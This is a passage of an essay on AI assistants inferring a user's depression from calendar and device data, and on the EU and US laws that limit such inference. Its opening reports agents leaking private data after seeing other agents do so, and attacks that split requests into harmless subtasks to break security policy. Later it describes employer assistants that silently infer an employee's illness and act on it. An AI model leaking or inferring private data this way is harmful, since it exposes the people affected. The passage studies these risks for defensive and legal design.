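Other agents' behaviour can also weaken an assistant's judgement. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a month on a social network for agents and found that an agent was eight times as likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing another do so. Leakage stayed above 37.8% even with privacy instructions. If voters influence one another in the same way, a group vote is less reliable than the same number of independent votes.

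### Combining judgement with barriers

Access rules and labels work no matter how persuasive the questioner is, but they cover only the combinations that someone foresaw. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites an attack that split legitimate requests into subtasks that were each harmless alone but together broke security policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. The paper calls inference from combined sources an unsolved problem in general. It also cites a monitor that raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93% by tracking which data each result depends on.

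A model can notice a combination that no rule mentions, and it can recognize what a sentence such as "Ana would rather not meet before eleven" implies. It can also miss the implication, or give in after repeated requests. It is therefore sensible to let the model refuse or shorten answers that the barrier allows, but not release answers that the barrier forbids. Then even if someone persuades the model to disclose private information, it can reveal only what the barrier permits.

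For combinations already on a list, ordinary code can record which pieces each recipient has received and withhold the piece that would complete the combination. A model still has to label what each answer contains, but this is easier than guessing a stranger's intentions.

When the model is unsure, it should ask Ana. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi et al., 2025) found that missing context causes many poor privacy judgements, and that filling it in raised precision by up to 13.3% and recall by up to 22.3%. Ana can say whether a request comes from her manager or from occupational health. She won't want to answer such questions every day, so her assistant should store the answer as a rule.

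Refusals can also reveal her depression. Suppose her assistant declines to share her calendar in 30% of the weeks when she is depressed and 5% of the weeks when she is well. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises her employer's estimate of the probability that she is depressed from 5% to 24%, more than the list of late free hours would have. If the assistant instead falls back on offering the same two afternoon hours every week, declining to say more looks like any other reply.

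## Meeting legal limits on combining and inferring personal data

Ana can choose what her own assistants send, but not what her employer's assistant concludes from it. How far the law can limit those conclusions depends on where she lives. EU law protects an inferred illness much as it protects a diagnosis. California lets people see many of the inferences companies draw about them but rarely forbids drawing them. Washington State's health data law is the most explicit about inferences, but it doesn't cover employees.

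### When an inferred illness counts as health data

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans the processing of certain kinds of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The restricted data includes health, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and trade union membership. To process other personal data, such as character traits and income, a company needs only an ordinary legal ground, which can be its own "legitimate interest". An inference that Ana is introverted therefore gets much less protection than an inference that she is depressed.

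In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that Article 9 covers data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information", as Inside Privacy quotes the judgment. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and published declarations online that could include the name of a spouse or partner. That name can suggest someone's sexual orientation, even though it is not sensitive in itself. According to Mondaq, Article 9 therefore covers facts that someone can learn only by deduction or cross-referencing. Fusion is a form of cross-referencing, so a company can't avoid Article 9 on the grounds that no single device recorded an illness.

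In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court said that the prohibition also applies whether or not the revealed information is true, and whether or not the company was looking for it. The employees at Ana's company who show all three signs without being depressed therefore have the same protection as those who are.

It is less clear how probable the inference must be. In a 2024 case about a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon (C-21/23), the Court held that the orders were health data even though some customers might be buying for someone else, so the inference doesn't have to be certain. But a medicine order is much stronger evidence than a list of free hours, which raises the probability of Ana's depression only from 5% to 10%. Neither ruling sets a minimum probability, but if any change in the odds were enough, nearly every calendar and step count would be health data.

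### The EU's unfinished changes

The European Commission considered narrowing Article 9 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that it proposed in November 2025. A leaked draft would have limited the strictest protection largely to data that reveals a sensitive fact directly. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reports that the Commission removed this change from the final proposal.

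The member states agreed on their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*) but adds two provisions that matter for assistants.

One proposed change would let companies rely on legitimate interest when they develop or operate AI. The privacy group noyb objects that this would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI". In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder Max Schrems calls the change a "digital expropriation". Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, gives a milder reading, in which companies would still have to weigh their interest against the person's because legitimate interest requires that test. The two readings differ on whether the new provision decides the outcome of the weighing in advance, and a court would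 probably have to settle that.

The other provision is an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that ends up in an AI system incidentally. According to the Council of the EU, it applies only if the company doesn't aim to process such data. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. An employer that asked its assistant to find depressed staff could not use this exception, but one whose assistant happened to read "Clinic, B" in a calendar might be able to. It would then be difficult to keep the appointment out of the assistant's outputs, since *InferPriv* found that replies can reveal a condition without naming it.

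None of this is law yet. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It must then negotiate with the member states. As of December 2026, Article 9 and the 2022 ruling apply unchanged.

### California and Washington State

The California Consumer Privacy Act counts an inference as personal information if a company draws it from other personal information to build a profile of someone. The statute lists psychological trends, predispositions and intelligence among the things a profile might reflect, so the definition covers character as well as illness. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that people who ask a company what it knows about them are entitled to the inferences it generated internally. The company doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, such as the formula it used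 to draw them.

The right to delete is narrower because it covers only information that the company collected *from* the consumer, not conclusions the company reached itself. Someone could therefore learn that a company has concluded she is depressed but have no right under this law to make it erase that conclusion. People can also limit a company's use of their sensitive information, but only if the company uses it to infer characteristics about them.

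California's newer regulations deal with Ana's situation more directly. Since January 2026, a business covered by the Act must assess the risks if it uses automated processing to infer workers' health, including mental health, from systematic observation. This requirement makes the employer write down what it is doing and why, but doesn't forbid the inference.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects "consumer health data", which expressly includes health information that a company derives from non-health data, by algorithm or any other means. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that scores shoppers on how likely they are to be pregnant. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs the data to provide something the consumer asked for. Sharing it requires separate consent, with the same exception, and selling it requires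 a signed authorisation. Consumers can also sue, which California's law allows only for certain data breaches. However, Washington's definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting in an employment context, so the Act would cover the maker of Ana's sleep app but not her employer's calendar assistant.

### Combining data across services and devices

The EU's Digital Markets Act limits combination itself, whatever the data reveals. It applies to *gatekeepers*, large companies that the Commission has designated, and to their *core platform services*, such as a search engine or a phone's operating system. Article 5(2), which the European Commission quotes in a decision document, requires the user's consent before a gatekeeper does any of the following:

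- combines personal data from a core service with data from its other services or from another company's
- uses data from a core service in a separate service of its own, or the reverse
- signs users in to other services in order to combine their data

The Digital Markets Act also requires consent for some uses of other companies' data in advertising. Legitimate interest is not enough for any of these. On the present wording, a gatekeeper would still need consent to combine data even if the Digital Omnibus relaxed the GDPR's rules for AI.

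The rule grew out of the German competition authority's action against Meta. *Assessing the Digital Markets Act's Effectiveness* (Lupacchini, 2026) treats it as turning that action into a general rule that applies in advance. Consent must meet certain conditions, including that users are offered a specific choice and that those who refuse can still use an equivalent service.

Meta tested those conditions from March 2024, when it began offering Facebook and Instagram users a choice between accepting advertising based on combined data and paying a monthly fee. The Commission found that this broke Article 5(2), partly because Meta did not offer an equivalent alternative that was less personalised. European Interest's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* gives the fine as €200 million. That was well under 1% of Meta's annual revenue, while the maximum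 is 10% of worldwide turnover. *A First Take on the European Commission's DMA Decision Against Meta* points out that the decision covers only the months to November 2024, because Meta then added a free option with less personalised ads.

Meta changed its offer again in 2026. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, analysed the new version and called on the Commission to impose periodic penalty payments where appropriate. PPC Land describes the same article as the most contested part of Meta's 2026 compliance report. Two years after the obligation began, Meta and its critics still disagreed about what counts as a valid choice.

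Article 5(2) also leaves out many assistants. At the end of 2025, the European Commission listed seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI was not among them, so ChatGPT could combine sleep data, bank accounts and email without triggering the rule. The Act allows the Commission to designate virtual assistants as core services, but none of the 23 services on its list was a virtual assistant. The rule could still apply to Siri if Apple combined Siri's data with data from iOS, which is on the list.

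Companies that are not gatekeepers must still follow the GDPR's general principles. In *Schrems v. Meta* (C-446/21), decided in October 2024, the Court of Justice held that a social network can't use all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type", as Mondaq quotes it. The ruling limits stockpiling personal data as well as advertising with it, and would count against an employer that kept years of calendar replies in case they became useful.

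Removing names could become an easier way to avoid these duties. According to Cornelißen, under the member states' position, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. Much would then depend on the recipient's own assessment of whether it can identify them. The GLOBEM data showed that a person's routine can be used to link their records, so a recipient with other records of Ana might identify her without a name.

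### Google and Fitbit

The most detailed legal barrier between device data and other data comes from Google's purchase of Fitbit. The European Commission worried that health data from Fitbit's watches would strengthen Google's already strong position in online advertising. It approved the purchase in December 2020 on terms set out in *Case M.9660* (2020).

Google promised not to use two kinds of data for advertising. The first, *Measured Body Data*, is information about a user's body, fitness or wellness that the devices' sensors collected or that the user typed into a Google or Fitbit health app. The second is location data from workout tracking. Both definitions include derived data, so Google can't calculate a stress score from someone's pulse and give the score to its advertising business. Google also can't send body data to another company to get it back for use in ads.

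The barrier works as follows:

1. Google keeps the data in a restricted store, apart from any data that its advertising services can reach. The Commission's press release calls this a "data silo" (European Commission (2020) summarises the terms in plain language).
2. Employees get access only after a documented review. The file for each person gives a reason and confirms that the person doesn't report to anyone in advertising.
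3. Any Google service that wants the data must explain why, list the types it will read, and have a plan for deleting its copies.
4. Google logs the access, and an independent monitoring trustee audits the records every six months and reports to the Commission.

The trustee can inspect Google's documents and question its staff. In January 2021 the European Commission approved the London branch of ING Bank for the role, according to its *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660*. The trustee also appoints a technical expert at Google's expense, presumably in part because banks don't usually inspect data stores. If Google broke the advertising promise, the approval of the merger would no longer apply.

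The commitments last until 17 December 2030. The Commission can extend the advertising restrictions by up to ten years. The clause that allows this doesn't cover the separate promise to let users decide whether other Google services, such as Search, Maps, YouTube or Google Assistant, may use their body data.

Under that separate promise, if a user agrees, Google Assistant can combine her sleep record with everything else it has about her and draw any conclusions from them, as long as the body data and anything derived from it stay out of advertising. Google's own health services don't have to offer the choice. Access for research is also permitted, so the commitments would not by themselves prevent work like SensorFM, the Google model that predicts mild depression from watch data. The commitments don't cover the phone's background location, where Ana's drop in trips would appear. They apply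 only to users in the European Economic Area and, under their own definition, the UK.

These gaps exist because the Commission was protecting competition in advertising and left privacy as such to other regulators. The design is good for that purpose, because an auditor can check who opened a data store much more easily than what they inferred from its contents.

### Inferences the EU bans outright

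Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Legislators doubted that such systems are reliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They also noted the imbalance of power at work and in education.

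The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which is data about someone's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or pulse. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission interprets the workplace ban the same way and excludes systems that infer emotion from written text. An assistant would therefore break the ban if it inferred that Ana was unhappy from the pauses and pitch of her voice in a meeting, but not if it inferred this from the transcript. The Act also doesn't count physical states such as pain or tiredness as emotions, so the ban doesn't cover inferring that Ana slept badly.

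The guidelines interpret the medical exception narrowly. Their examples of what remains banned include a system for detecting burnout or depression at work, even though depression is an illness and not simply an emotion. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but an employer would be unwise to rely on calling such a system a "wellbeing" tool.

Two other bans concern private states. One forbids using biometric data to sort individuals by inferred race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation, but it does not cover health. The other forbids using only a profile or an assessment of someone's personality to predict that they will commit a crime. Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk. This year the EU postponed some duties, including the stricter ones for high-risk systems, in an amendment that Cornelißen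 notes has been in force since July.

### Ana's case

The outcome for Ana depends on who draws the conclusion and which data they use.

| What happens | EU | California | Washington State |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker of her assistant estimates her depression for her | Needs her explicit consent, in practice | Allowed; she can ask to see the estimate | Allowed with consent, or if a service she requested needs it |
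| The maker passes the estimate to her employer | Needs explicit consent to that disclosure | She can limit it | Needs separate consent, and a signed authorisation for a sale |
| Her employer estimates it from her free hours | Article 9 forbids it without an exception | Allowed, perhaps with a risk assessment | The health data law doesn't apply |
| Her employer estimates her mood from her voice at work | Banned | Allowed, perhaps with a risk assessment | The health data law doesn't apply |

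The table covers only the laws described here. Disability law in the US, for example, separately restricts what employers may ask about employees' health.

In the EU, an employer would struggle to justify the third row. Regulators doubt that employees can freely consent when their employer asks, and the exception for occupational medicine depends on professional secrecy, which a calendar assistant can't offer. The employer's best argument is that a list of free hours isn't health data, but that argument is much weaker once the employer uses the list to estimate health.

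A user's own assistant can more easily comply with the law if it runs entirely on her phone. The GDPR doesn't apply to what people do with data for purely personal purposes, and a maker that never receives her records has far fewer legal obligations. If the maker is a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act and combines her records on its own servers, it needs her consent under Article 5(2) of that Act as well as Article 9 of the GDPR.

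### A right to reasonable inferences

Suppose Ana's employer concludes that she is introverted and unlikely to cope with pressure. In the EU, Article 9 probably doesn't apply, because neither claim is about her health. The emotion ban doesn't apply either if the employer drew these conclusions from her calendar. Her employer could pass her over for promotion because of a guess she has no practical way to disprove.

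Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt addressed this gap in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argue that European data protection law gives people more control over the data they provide than over what companies conclude from it, though the conclusions often do more harm. Someone can correct a wrong address, but it is much harder to "correct" a prediction or an opinion. Their proposal covers high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation and are hard to verify, and that feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to show

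- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference,
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and
- that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an inference that failed these tests.

The third test alone would stop Ana's employer. At a company of 10,000, the invented rates mean that 200 depressed employees and 1,900 others would list no free hours before eleven. An employer who took this as a sign of depression would be wrong for about nine in ten of them. The other two tests are needed because accuracy isn't enough. Even a method that was always right would use scheduling data to learn about an illness, and a promotion decision shouldn't depend on that illness.

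No EU or US law contains the proposed right in this form. The Court of Justice has partly filled this gap by applying Article 9 to indirect evidence of illness, but the article still doesn't cover character traits. The proposal would also require companies to justify many harmless guesses unless "high-risk" is clearly defined.

#### Conclusions that nobody stores

When a manager asks who should lead a project, an employer's assistant can infer from Ana's free hours that she is depressed, recommend someone else, and save only the recommendation. In *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, a student essay on US law, Ogbogu (2026) argues that rights to access, correct and delete data depend on there being a record to find. Companies can also repeat an inference after deleting it, because the model can still produce it.

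In the EU, the problem is mostly proving that an inference was made. The GDPR covers any operation on personal data, so an inference can be illegal even if it is never stored. But if Ana asks her employer for a copy of her data, she may receive a calendar and a list of recommendations, with no sign of the inference that connects them. The member states' position would also let companies refuse unfounded or excessive requests more easily.

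Ogbogu proposes requiring organisations that deploy large models to audit what those models can infer and to publish impact assessments. The assessments would help, but the audits would not separate good products from bad ones, because almost any capable language model can connect broken sleep with depression, including the one in Ana's own health assistant.

Testing what the finished product does would be more useful. A regulator could invent pairs of equally qualified employees who differ only in their free hours, then ask the employer's assistant to recommend people for projects. If it consistently favoured those with free mornings, the regulator would have evidence of unequal treatment without finding a stored conclusion. This wouldn't prove that the assistant had inferred an illness, since it might have favoured them because they could attend early meetings. The employer would then have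 to explain why mornings matter for the job, which is close to what Wachter and Mittelstadt want companies to do in advance.

Such tests need access to the product and many trials. Until regulators run them routinely, limits on which data an assistant may read will be easier to enforce than limits on what it may infer. The Fitbit trustee can compare the people who opened a data store with those who had permission, but nobody can check a model's unrecorded inferences this way.
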